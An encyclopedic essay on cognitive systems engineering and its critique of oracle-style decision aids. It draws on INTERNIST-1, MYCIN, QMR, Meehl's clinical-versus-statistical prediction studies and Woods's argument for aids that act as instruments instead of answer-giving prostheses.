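# Cognitive systems engineering and its critique of oracle-style decision aids

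## Expert systems and the study of people working with machines

Cognitive systems engineering is the study and design of people and machines doing cognitive work together, such as diagnosing a fault, watching over a reactor or planning a flight. The psychologists Erik Hollnagel and David Woods began it in the early 1980s. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how experienced people decide under pressure, became one of their closest allies. Much of their writing concerns decision aids that take in data and return a finished answer for a person to accept or reject. These can be called oracle-style aids. When the field began, the leading examples were expert systems.

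### What an expert system contained

An expert system is a program that reasons from rules or other knowledge taken from human specialists. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" usually questioned a specialist and wrote down what the specialist knew in a form the program could use. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, date the first demonstrations to the early 1970s and say they matched human experts on narrow but hard tasks.

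INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program from the University of Pittsburgh, was less narrow than most. Miller, Pople and Myers describe it in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* as covering the whole of internal medicine. Jack Myers was an eminent physician and Harry Pople a computer scientist. Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student in 1973. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) gives an unusually frank account of how the program worked.

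The first version reasoned from the causes of disease. The team abandoned it after a year because running time grew exponentially with the number of findings in a case. The second version was more like a very large table, with a profile for each disease that listed 85 findings on average. Each finding in a profile had two numbers. The "evoking strength", from 0 to 5, recorded how strongly the finding points to the disease. The "frequency", from 1 to 5, recorded how often patients with the disease have the finding. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, fever scores 0 and 4. Most patients have it, but so many other illnesses cause fever that it doesn't point to any one disease. Mallory bodies, which are protein clumps visible in a liver biopsy, score 3 and 3. About half of patients have them, and alcoholic hepatitis is their most common cause. Each finding also had an "import", a number that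 didn't depend on the disease and recorded how important it was to explain the finding. One of the final diagnoses had to account for any finding with the highest import.

Myers had a photographic memory and could have dictated the profiles, but he departed from the usual method by insisting on published evidence. A finding went in only if two independent groups had reported it. Each profile took a contributor two to four weeks of full-time work and required reading 50 to 250 articles. Miller estimates that the knowledge base has taken about 50 person-years of work.

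### One consultation

Woods, then at Westinghouse's research centre in Pittsburgh, described the steps of a typical session with a hypothetical "machine expert" in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). He left readers to judge how closely it resembled real products, but added that people had built expert systems on this pattern.

Suppose a physician with a puzzling patient starts a session with an expert system. The program controls the data gathering, prompting for symptoms and test results, which the physician supplies. It then displays a diagnosis, or several ranked by some measure of likelihood. (In other fields, the answer might be a repair or a plan.) Some programs can also display a justification on request. The physician then acts on the answer or overrides it.

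With INTERNIST-1, all this took 60 to 90 minutes. The physician had to translate the case into a fixed vocabulary that eventually reached 5,000 findings, type them in, and watch while the program slowly worked through them. The translation lost some information. Miller gives the example of a patient with acute appendicitis, whose pain starts around the navel and moves to the lower right within hours, followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease might have had pain in the lower right and fever for a long time, and only later pain around the navel. These histories are quite different to a physician, but in the program's vocabulary they differed by only one entry, "acute" rather than "chronic" abdominal pain.

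The comparison with an oracle comes from within medical computing. Miller and Masarie (1990) used it in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* to describe the approach INTERNIST-1 had followed, in which the physician brings a question, takes no part in the reasoning and receives a verdict. They argued that such an ambitious model was partly to blame for the poor acceptance of diagnostic expert systems. Miller later explained that he dropped the model because few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case, so few need a program to take over the whole case. His group went on to build quick reference tools on the same knowledge base.

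### Control rooms after Three Mile Island

Cognitive systems engineering began elsewhere, among people who ran dangerous plants and whose jobs automation had been changing for years. *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* (Flach, 2017) summarises the view of Jens Rasmussen, a control engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. As automatic controllers took over running plants from moment to moment, the operators moved up to supervising and planning. Rasmussen knew the limits of such controllers. Sooner or later a plant would get into a state that its designers had not foreseen, and the supervisors would have to notice, work out what was wrong and improvise a response.

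Risø had studied operators well before the subject became urgent. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (2001) recounts, among other projects, the introduction of a prototype digital console in a research reactor and two field studies of professionals at work. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down while its operators misread what was happening inside. Woods and Hollnagel, in *Anomaly Response*, call the accident a "fundamental surprise". The accident prompted an international effort to re-examine how teams of operators handle emergencies, and to replace analogue control rooms with digital ones that might support the operators better.

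Hollnagel took part in that effort at Risø. According to Sanderson's *Understanding Cognitive Work* (2017), Hollnagel, Rasmussen and a colleague had many different kinds of records to deal with in 1981, including event reports, interviews and recordings from training simulators. They wanted one framework for all of them that engineers could use as a working tool. In *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems*, Hollnagel and Lind (1982) made the general complaint that technology had produced systems so complex that neither control theory nor human factors, the established study of how people use equipment, could solve the problems these systems raised.

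Research on cockpits came later. *David Woods*, a short biography from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, dates Woods's studies of flight-deck automation with NASA to the 1990s.

### The person and the machine as one system

Hollnagel and Woods wrote the field's founding paper, *Cognitive systems engineering: New wine in new bottles*, in the second half of 1981 and published it in a journal in 1983 (reprinted 1999). They argued that the study of people and machines had mostly focused on operators' physical abilities, meaning what they can see, reach and endure. They proposed to work at the level of cognitive functions, which required a new unit of study.

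They called the unit a cognitive system. By their definition, which Flach quotes in full, such a system pursues goals, uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and to change its plans, and can look at a problem in more than one way. It is "concept driven" as well as "data driven", meaning that its expectations guide what it looks for and it does more than react to incoming signals. People plainly qualify, while machines, they thought, might or might not. Their more important claim was that the whole formed by a person and a machine "is definitely a cognitive system".

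Woods wrote in 1985 that human and artificial cognitive systems can together form a third type, a single joint cognitive system. Cognitive systems engineers think the performance of this joint system is what matters.

A driver using satellite navigation is an everyday example. The driver has a destination, knows some of the roads and changes plan when one of them is closed. The unit tracks the car and computes a new route after a missed turn. Even if the route is correct and the driver is watching the traffic, the car can miss its exit because the instruction came three seconds too late. An engineer who tests only the route will find nothing wrong, but one who treats the driver and unit as a single system will count the missed exit as a failure and look for its cause in the timing between them.

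It is widely accepted that operators have a mental model of their machine. In their 1983 paper, Hollnagel and Woods added that the machine contains an "image" of its operator, because its design embodies assumptions about the person who will use it. For example, the design of a navigation unit that announces a turn 200 metres ahead embodies the assumption that drivers can judge that distance at speed. The designer's job is to make such assumptions match how real users think, as well as their eyesight and reach.

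The definitions shifted over time. The 1983 version included "symbol manipulation" in what a cognitive system does, which was how most researchers in artificial intelligence then thought of intelligence. By 2005 that phrase had gone. In *Cognitive systems*, a review of the two books in which Hollnagel and Woods restated their position, Bade (2008) gives the later wording, in which a cognitive system can modify its behaviour on the basis of experience to achieve "anti-entropic ends". In other words, it can keep itself, or the process it controls, from sliding into disorder. The definition of a joint system also widened. As Sanderson reports the 2005 definition, a joint cognitive system is a cognitive system together with other cognitive systems, or with objects or rules that it uses in its work. A driver with a paper map would now count, and so would a whole fire service. This breadth helps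 anyone studying organisations, but one can learn very little from the label alone about whether a particular machine is any good. For decision aids, the narrower sense of a person together with a machine is usually the relevant one.

The field's name has caused confusion. Flach reports Hollnagel's remark that it can mean either systems engineering done from a cognitive point of view or the engineering of cognitive systems. Its founders meant the second. The first is closer to what the psychologist Donald Norman called "cognitive engineering", a kind of applied cognitive science whose aims included making devices pleasant to use.

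Woods describes cognitive work as a triad of agents, artefacts and the outside world, and Sanderson concludes that researchers cannot study the three separately and add up the results. They therefore have to watch qualified people handle realistic problems with the tools they use at work, rather than college students solving puzzles in a laboratory.

### Klein and the fire commanders

Klein came to much the same rule from research on decisions. Textbook models at the time described deciding as listing the options, scoring each one on several dimensions, and picking the highest total. In 1985 his company, Klein Associates of Ohio, took a contract from the US Army to find out whether experienced people decide that way when they have almost no time. The Army hoped the results would help in building automated decision aids, though the study itself looked only at people.

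Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' service. Each officer recounted a difficult incident, and the interviewers then went back over it to find the points where the officer could have acted differently. The 32 incidents contained 156 such decision points. The interviewers had expected to hear about agonising choices but heard almost none. At 127 of the points, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and, with it, the typical response. Most decisions took under a minute. The officers compared options at only 18 points, eight of which came from one week-long fire at an oil pumping station, which was unlike anything the crews had met before.

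The researchers based the recognition-primed decision model on this. A commander notices cues at the scene, such as the colour of the smoke and the type of building, and matches them to a prototype formed over hundreds of earlier fires. The prototype comes with a course of action and a set of expectations. If events don't match the expectations, the commander reassesses.

One case shows the last step. An officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back. The water had little effect. He tried again, and noticed that the place was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought it more likely that he had reacted to a mismatch, because the heat,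 the noise and the effect of the water did not go together as they had in his experience.

The researchers acknowledged most of the study's limits. It relied on the commanders' memory and introspection. Interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves because the commanders could not think of any, and nobody measured whether two coders would classify the same decision alike. The most important limit for decision aids is that the researchers described how commanders decide but did not score whether the decisions were right. The model therefore gives good reason to doubt that an expert under pressure wants a table of scored options, but it does not show how often the expert's first recognition is correct or whether a machine would have done better.

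### Where the three differ

Hollnagel is the theorist of the two and was the principal author of the 2005 book on foundations. Bade traces Hollnagel's position to papers from the 1970s that rejected the standard picture of the mind as an information processor, and reports that at a 1983 conference Hollnagel denied that "human error" can be observed. Woods, who has worked with Hollnagel since 1979, led the companion volume of practical cases and has been more willing to borrow from mainstream psychology. In his 1985 article, Woods argues that aids should help people reach decisions rather than decide for them, and he looks to applied cognitive psychology for models and data.

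Klein's recognition-primed model describes one experienced person, and it would apply even to a commander whose only equipment was a hose. Hollnagel and Woods instead treat competence as belonging to the person and the tools together. The two views coexist with little conflict in the later papers that Klein and Woods wrote together on making machines into team players. But a designer following Klein would start with what the expert already recognises, while one following Hollnagel and Woods would start with how the work passes between the expert and the machine.

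## The case for a machine that gives the answer

Szolovits and Pauker recall that work on medical programs began largely because people expected a severe shortage of well-trained physicians. If a program could reach the same conclusions as a specialist, doctors in places without specialists could use them. On this view, an oracle-style aid is as good as its answers, and the way to judge it is to compare them with experts' answers.

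### Ten cases of meningitis

MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford, chose antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. An early test on blood infections gave encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the judges had not been blinded and disagreed about the right treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a second test, designed to blind the judges.

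A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a fellow in the specialty, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case, based on a written summary up to the start of treatment. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, rated every prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. They saw the prescriptions in random order and did not know that one prescriber was a computer program.

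The judges accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism, as did only the doctors who had treated the patients and three of the faculty members. Those doctors had prescribed cautiously, giving two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

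The result is better evidence that MYCIN matched specialists than that it surpassed them. MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, and the highest-rated faculty member received 50. Most judges accepted MYCIN's prescription in seven of the ten cases, the same number as for the treating doctors. Disagreement among the judges also limited how well anyone could score. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the eight judges prescribed penicillin, but the other four judges rated this unacceptable because they wanted a second drug as well.

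Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN did well partly because it was systematic. One patient had tuberculous meningitis, and the clue was a week of headache and other neurological symptoms before admission. Five of the ten prescribers missed it, giving drugs that don't work against tuberculosis or no drugs. A program that checks every risk factor every time doesn't overlook a disease because it is rare. MYCIN's knowledge was also more recent than any textbook's, and for one case the recommended treatment had appeared only in the latest specialist journals.

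Ten cases is a small sample, as the researchers acknowledged. The comparison also covered only one part of a doctor's work, choosing a drug. Somebody had already examined the patients, ordered the tests and written down the relevant facts.

### Nineteen cases from Boston

INTERNIST-1 had a harder task, since it had to find the diagnosis, or several, across the whole of internal medicine. It scored diseases using its disease profiles. A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings that it could explain, from 1 point for an evoking strength of 0 up to 80 points for a 5. It lost points for findings that it usually produces but the patient lacked, and for the patient's findings that it could not explain. For alcoholic hepatitis, a fever added only 1 point, but the absence of fever subtracted 15. The program then compared the leading disease with its true competitors, meaning diseases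 that would explain no further findings if added to it. If the leader was at least 90 points ahead, the program made it the diagnosis. Otherwise it asked more questions. After each diagnosis, it set aside the findings it had explained and started again on the rest.

Miller and colleagues tested the program on published case records from the Massachusetts General Hospital, in which an invited expert discusses a difficult case before the pathologist reveals the answer. This let them compare the program with both the hospital's own clinicians and the expert discussants. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses.

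| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated as definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, offered as the most likely | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses given | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program did about as well as the clinicians and clearly worse than the discussants. That was impressive for such simple arithmetic, but its builders judged it too unreliable for clinical use. Its most common error was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. One patient had low blood potassium and hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Low potassium can contribute to encephalopathy, so it needed its own explanation. But because low potassium appeared in the profile for encephalopathy, the program counted it as explained and did not search for another cause.

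The choice of cases favoured the program. The researchers went through 42 cases and kept only those whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base, which covered roughly 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. They reasoned that a program can't find a disease it has no profile for, so the other cases would not test its reasoning fairly. That is reasonable for a study of reasoning, but a doctor with a puzzling patient can't know beforehand whether the program covers the disease.

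### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists had an older and more radical argument for taking the answer from a procedure. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner will break parole or a student will pass a course. A clinician can weigh the information mentally, or a clerk can put it through a fixed formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

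*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas and other mechanical rules across 136 studies. The mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16%. Clinicians' experience did not close the gap. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview, where one might expect human judgement to be most useful. In many studies the two methods were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula if it costs less to use.

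The usual explanation is consistency. A clinician who sees the same file twice may weigh it differently the second time, and often never learns how the case turned out. A formula gives the same answer each time, and its weights come from recorded outcomes. Letting people adjust its answer brings the inconsistency back. Meehl allowed an exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the clinician learns that he has just broken his leg, the clinician should overrule the formula. But Meehl and his later collaborators warned that people see far more "broken legs" than there are, so their corrections do harm on balance.

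This is the most direct challenge to cognitive systems engineering, because it implies that the person can make the joint system worse. It applies to expert systems only in part. Their builders took the rules and numbers mostly from specialists' judgement and reading, and seldom estimated them from outcomes, so a program like MYCIN was as consistent as a formula but lacked its statistical basis. Meehl's comparison also begins after somebody has decided what to record and what to predict. Those choices are settled in advance for parole decisions, but making them may be most of the problem in a control room during an accident.

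### Good answers that few doctors used

If a program gave good answers and doctors still didn't want them, its builders could treat the doctors' reluctance separately from the quality of the answers. MYCIN's builders do so explicitly in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. Doctors never used MYCIN routinely, and its builders decided against a clinical trial because they expected doctors to reject it "for mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance".

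Physicians had substantial practical reasons not to use MYCIN. Most were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. To consult the program, they would have had to find a terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a session could take 30 minutes to an hour. Users also had to wait for MYCIN to ask about a fact, even one that was obviously crucial. This was partly for the programmers' convenience, because a program that controlled the dialogue could ask questions with one- or two-word answers and would not need to understand English.

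The builders first tried to win acceptance by having their programs explain their advice. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, argued that people would more readily accept a program that could do this. MYCIN could display the rules behind a conclusion. The team believed that doctors had rejected purely statistical programs largely because those programs could not explain their advice.

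*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a survey of 146 physicians, of whom 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing and 61 were other doctors connected with Stanford. Edward Shortliffe had been the main developer of MYCIN. On a scale from −2 to +2, the doctors gave their highest rating, 1.42, to a program's ability to explain its decisions. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, so they did not consider perfection necessary. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The survey is good evidence of what these doctors said they wanted, but nearly half of them had no experience with computers, and what people ask for in a questionnaire may differ from what they will use when they are busy.

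The second remedy was to fit the program into the working day. ONCOCIN, MYCIN's successor, advised on chemotherapy for patients enrolled in experimental treatment plans, and Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in May 1981. Its screen imitated the paper form that doctors already filled in at each visit, so five to seven minutes at the terminal replaced that paperwork. Doctors could enter most items in any order or leave them blank, and could change the recommended treatment. At first the program interrupted them with extra questions and required them to justify even trivial changes of dose, but the team changed both features after doctors complained. One of the most popular additions was a printout of the doctor's notes on the visit, which saved the time needed to dictate them.

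ONCOCIN still worked out a treatment plan and presented it for approval. Its builders had changed how the program delivered its advice a great deal, but had changed the basic division of labour less. They still described the difficulty as one of acceptance. Anyone who judges the doctor and program as a joint cognitive system would already count an hour of retyping laboratory results as poor performance.

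ONCOCIN was unusual in being used at all. The New England Journal of Medicine article *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987) reported that few, if any, programs had an active role as consultants to physicians.

### From INTERNIST-1 to QMR

INTERNIST-1's builders went further than MYCIN's and changed the division of labour. Their project split in two in the mid-1980s. Pople worked on a successor, CADUCEUS, which was meant to reason better by taking account of the timing, location and severity of an illness. This required much richer disease profiles, and the medical literature seldom reported the details. According to Miller, Myers said he had already put a person-decade of work into the knowledge base and did not have another person-century left in him.

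Miller and Myers kept the knowledge base as it was and changed what a physician could do with it. Their program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), ran on an ordinary personal computer, whereas running INTERNIST-1 directly required a grant-supported account at a Stanford computing facility. QMR was a set of tools, and the physician chose which to use and when. Most of the tools took a few seconds to a few minutes.

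The simplest tools worked like an electronic textbook. A doctor who suspected lupus could ask which findings from the history and examination would do most to confirm it. Other tools combined pieces of the knowledge base. Given a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR listed 135 possibilities in order, starting with an infection of the heart lining. The doctor could also propose a diagnosis for QMR to critique. QMR listed the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that the patient lacked, and the findings that would be useful to check next. Here the doctor forms the hypothesis and the program tests it, reversing their roles in an INTERNIST-1 consultation.

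QMR was several years old when Miller and Masarie published their paper on the "Greek Oracle" in 1990. Shortliffe, MYCIN's main developer, agreed with them. He wrote in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* in 1991 that the oracle model had wasted physicians' special skill in observation and given them too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to a case.

Miller now describes the intelligent clinician as the most important component of computer-assisted diagnosis. This is a large concession, and it is close to what Hollnagel and Woods had been arguing from outside medicine. But he bases this view on practical experience with INTERNIST-1 rather than on a trial comparing the two designs. QMR's most elaborate tool was also still a full consultation, much like INTERNIST-1's.

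Giving physicians control did not make QMR a lasting success either. When the team demonstrated it to physicians, an hour's lecture was not enough. Able clinicians expected functions it didn't have and overlooked ones it did, and only those who practised on their own problems with an experienced user beside them went on to use it. Miller suspects that sales eventually faltered because buyers did not get this training. Szolovits and Pauker suggest that users may also tire of programs this broad because they raise so many irrelevant possibilities. In *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems* (1994), Miller accepted that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, though he thought this gave a misleading picture of the state of the art.

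The case for dropping the oracle also depends on how good the machine is. INTERNIST-1 missed 18 diagnoses where the expert discussants missed eight, so a design that left a skilled physician with nothing to do but type wasted the better diagnostician. Meehl's argument is about tasks where the formula is more accurate than the person and the person's adjustments make the result worse, and the move to QMR doesn't address it. One could agree with Miller and Masarie about the programs of the 1970s and still think that a machine clearly better than its users should give them the answer.

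## Woods's objection, and the machine as prosthesis or instrument

In *Cognitive Technologies*, an article in the fourth 1985 issue of AI Magazine (later writers often date it to 1986), Woods objected to the job that builders leave for the user when they concentrate on the machine's answers. He meant the objection to hold even for a program that is "usually correct", meaning that it gives the right answer more often than its users would. He cited the blinded test of MYCIN as an example of how builders judged such programs, and he didn't dispute its result.

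### The person as an interface

Designers of expert systems usually relied on the user to supply facts and carry out the system's recommendations. Woods argued that they were using the person as an interface between the machine and the world, to gather data for the program and filter out its bad solutions.

In 1983 Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber suggested letting physicians report facts they considered important, even if the program did nothing with them. Woods quoted the suggestion as a sign of how far designers would go to get users to accept the machine's solution. MYCIN's builders saw acceptance as a separate problem, but Woods thought users' reluctance very often came from a fault in the design, such as the machine's control of the session.

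The machine's control follows from the division of labour, since only the program can determine which fact it needs next. Woods cited research showing that machine control can harm both users and overall performance, but it concerned other kinds of work. One study evaluated a hot strip steel mill, and another examined health complaints and stress among people working at video displays. His example closest to expert systems was an engineer's account of designing integrated circuits. The program is built to do the whole job itself, but it stops with five wires unconnected. The engineer must finish without knowing why the program put things where it did, and so has to rethink the problem from the beginning.

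Even a program that works as intended may give the user a ranked list of possibilities instead of one clear answer, and the top one is not always the one to act on. A physician might sensibly treat the second most likely disease first if it could kill the patient overnight. Woods also pointed out that the scores were often good only for ranking, although the display made the gaps between them look meaningful. In INTERNIST-1, for example, a disease with 160 points ranked above one with 80 but was not twice as likely.

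### Responsibility without authority

The user is responsible for the outcome and can, in principle, overrule the machine. Woods argued that a user who can only accept or reject a finished answer may not have that authority in practice. He called this the responsibility-authority double bind and expected users to escape it in one of two ways. Some would always reject the machine's answers, finding grounds to call it unreliable. Others would never overrule it, because the consequences of being wrong alone would be too serious. Referral to a human specialist seldom creates this problem, because the specialist generally takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it.

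Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, describe three ways a user can be blamed. Suppose a program diagnoses pneumonia. If the physician overrules it and the patient does have pneumonia, she ignored good advice. If she accepts the diagnosis and the patient has a blood clot in the lung, she trusted a machine that everyone knew could err. If she rightly doubts the program but fails to find the clot herself, she is still blamed. This holds even if the program's builders call its output "advice". Those who review the case afterwards know how it ended, which she could not have known when she made her decision.

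The 1985 article supported its claim of a double bind with reports on industrial automation and on earlier decision aids that did not use artificial intelligence. Woods and colleagues later added a study by Larry Hirschhorn (1993) of a nuclear power plant where a rule book in effect took the machine's place. After Three Mile Island, regulators encouraged utilities to write detailed procedures, and this plant's managers required staff to follow them word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Workers were in the wrong if they departed from a procedure, and also if they followed one that turned out to be inadequate. Operators could be fined personally. The official process for requesting changes was slow, so the staff developed a covert way of working that one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

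Woods and colleagues call the evidence "limited but consistent", which seems fair. Apart from the nuclear plant, they rely mainly on a 1987 study of technicians using an expert system. The plant's procedures were also compulsory, whereas a physician may formally ignore a program. The tightness of the bind must therefore depend partly on the employer. A hospital could loosen the bind without changing the program by protecting doctors who gave reasons for overruling it. Charles Billings, an aviation safety researcher, argued more generally in 1991 that people must keep effective authority over safe operation if they are to remain responsible for it. Woods and colleagues endorse this rule.

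### Checking someone else's answer

Users gain little from the authority to overrule a machine if they can't tell when it is wrong. Woods mostly asked questions about how they could tell. Users might notice that an answer looks odd for the type of problem, or remember that the program usually fails in a certain situation. He said very little was known about how well people do this. While a program is being built, specialists and knowledge engineers find and correct its mistakes. After delivery, users have to do this themselves, though they may have less expertise and no way to repair the rules.

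Filtering also takes skill, which people gain by practising. If the program does the diagnosing, the user gets less practice at the skill needed to catch its errors. Woods supported this argument by quoting a British report on technology and employment and pointing to similar worries about automatic control, but offered no figures for lost skill.

He had some first-hand information about why commercial developers might do little to help. Some worried about showing users the list of rules behind an answer, because a competitor who collected enough of these lists could build a similar product. Developers of diagnostic programs sometimes also dismissed explanations that would teach users to diagnose better, fearing that newly skilled employees would leave and compete with the company.

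A careful user could work out an answer independently and then compare it with the machine's. Woods called this arrangement redundant, as opposed to diverse, a distinction he borrowed from equipment reliability. A second pump of the same make protects a plant if the first one wears out, but not if both have the same design flaw. A physician and a program that reason in the same way from the same typed findings could also miss the same things. In a diverse arrangement, each contributes something that the other lacks. Woods left open which arrangement would be more reliable in general. He accepted that redundancy might be right where the problem is memory lapses or human inconsistency. Such inconsistency is the usual explanation for why formulas predict better than clinicians.

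### Better than either alone

Woods set a demanding standard for the joint system: the person and machine together should perform better than either could alone.

A made-up example shows what this requires. Suppose a program is right in 80 of 100 cases and a physician in 70, and that their errors are unrelated. Both will be right in 56 cases, only the program in 24, only the physician in 14 and neither in 6. A physician who always accepts the program's answer scores 80, so she adds nothing. If she picks at random whenever they disagree, she scores about 75, which is worse than the program alone. To beat the program, she has to choose correctly in at least 25 of the 38 cases where only one of them is right. Perfect choices would bring the score to 94. But if she is right only when the program is also right, even perfect choices can't bring the score above 80.

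The arithmetic assumes two finished answers and a choice between them. Woods hoped that if the physician and program exchanged partial knowledge while the problem was still open, they might also solve some of the six cases that neither could solve alone. He concluded that with the oracle-style design, the pair was unlikely to outperform the machine alone and might do worse. Mathematical models of an automatic detector followed by a human monitor gave some support to the possibility of doing worse, but he inferred from the earlier steps that this was the likely result for expert systems.

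Woods's criterion does not include cost. A hospital with no specialist might want a program that only matches one, even if the hospital's doctors add nothing to its answers. Woods did allow for full automation in one case, where the problem is that the workplace is dangerous for people.

More generally, he wanted designers to find out which part of the present work is the bottleneck before they build anything. The fact that people diagnose less well than one would like is not enough reason to have a machine diagnose instead. Field studies had found several possible bottlenecks. Operators sometimes fixate on an explanation they settled on early. They reason poorly about whether one event would have happened without another. They also have trouble finding the right data for the moment and putting it together.

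These faults call for different aids. Someone who fixates needs help to consider more possibilities. Woods asked whether a program that announces its own answer might lead them to consider fewer, but had no experiment that settled the question. Someone who can't find the relevant data needs a better display. In the MYCIN trial, half of the prescribers missed a case of tuberculous meningitis. If they hadn't thought of tuberculosis, a reminder to consider it might have been enough, and a program that chose all the drugs would be doing much more than they needed. A designer who starts from the technology risks solving the wrong problem, which Woods, borrowing a phrase, called an error of the third kind.

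### How human advisers help

Woods used studies of human advisers as evidence of what good advice looks like. In two papers from 1980, James Alty and Michael Coombs studied the advisory services of university computing centres, where users brought their problems to a specialist. They recorded the conversations and asked the participants for their views of them.

In the unsatisfactory encounters, the adviser was firmly in control. He asked for specific information, thought it over and produced a solution, with little indication of how he had reached it. He gave little help in defining the problem, and his solution usually solved a problem but often not the one that mattered. For instance, a user might ask why a command fails and get a corrected command, even though her whole approach won't produce the result she wants. Woods saw a "striking parallel" between these encounters and a session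 with an expert system.

In the more successful encounters, the user and the adviser each knew part of what was needed. The user was experienced with computers and had a task in some other field, and the adviser knew the local system. They shared control while they worked out which facts were important and used them to define the problem better. This required each to step outside his own specialty.

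This is some of the best evidence in the article, because it compares ways of giving advice directly. But in the successful encounters, as Woods describes them, the user was also already a partial expert. Sharing control may have made those conversations better, or perhaps only fairly expert users can share control, and they would have done well anyway. A novice who can't say what is wrong may need a more directive adviser. The studies therefore support his case best for users like physicians and engineers, who bring considerable knowledge.

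Woods thought that most users of expert systems were like that. Since no one can keep up with a whole field, real problems often require several specialists, and part of being an expert is knowing how to combine what they say. A good adviser should be able to take part in this and answer questions such as what would happen if the user tried a certain step, what side effects the step might have, and what has to be in place first. On this view, a consultant is a member of the problem solver's staff, and the problem solver stays in charge.

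The same complaint came from outside the school. Whitley (1990) argued in *Expert systems* that conventional designs overemphasize getting the answer, when many people with a problem care more about how it was reached. Someone who understands the process can allow for circumstances missing from the program's knowledge base, or look for an alternative when the answer is undesirable.

### One task, two designs

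The two kinds of aid got their names a few years after *Cognitive Technologies*. The British psychologist James Reason titled a 1987 paper *Cognitive aids in process environments: prostheses or tools?* The school usually calls the second kind an "instrument" and usually cites Woods and Roth (1988), in *Cognitive Engineering*, for the contrast. In this usage, a prosthesis is meant to replace or make up for deficient human judgement, whereas an instrument is an aid that a competent person uses while working out the answer.

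The difference is easiest to see when the task stays the same. Neufeld, Callele and colleagues worked on tracing anatomical outlines in *A contribution to the theory and practice of cognitive prostheses*. To build a three-dimensional model of an organ, an anatomist traces its outline on images of successive thin slices of the body, a millimetre or less apart. The work is tedious but requires medical knowledge, because the boundaries can be subtle.

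A program designed as a prosthesis detects the edges and returns a finished outline. It will make some mistakes, especially in noisy images, and the anatomist has to find and correct them. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this may take longer than tracing the outline by hand.

Their own design works as an instrument. The anatomist clicks on the boundary and moves the mouse roughly along it, and the line snaps to the edge that the program detects. The line is blue where the program rates the edge as certain, white where it is probable and yellow where it is doubtful. The white and yellow stretches lead the line forward. The anatomist can confirm a probable stretch with a mouse gesture. If the line is heading towards the wrong tissue, the anatomist can recalibrate the program on the spot or draw that stretch by hand.

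Both designs could use the same edge detector, but they differ in when the anatomist finds out about an error and what she can do about it. In Neufeld and colleagues' design, the user watches the line as it grows and can redirect it. They call the user the "sensor" in a control loop, which sounds like the role Woods complained about, but the user of an expert system supplies the data and then waits. They argue from the design that the worst case is no slower than tracing by hand, which leaves out the effort of watching the leash. In a clear image, where the program seldom goes wrong, having it produce the finished outline might well be quicker.

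Woods and colleagues describe the prosthesis form as very brittle, meaning prone to fail in situations its designers did not foresee, and cite the 1987 technician study. They also cite a simpler experiment by Smith and Goodman (1984), in which people assembled an electrical circuit from written instructions. Those who got only a list of steps made more errors than those whose instructions also related the steps to the structure and function of the device. The experiment didn't involve a decision aid, but it supports the general idea that people follow guidance better when they understand its purpose.

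### "Prosthesis" as a compliment

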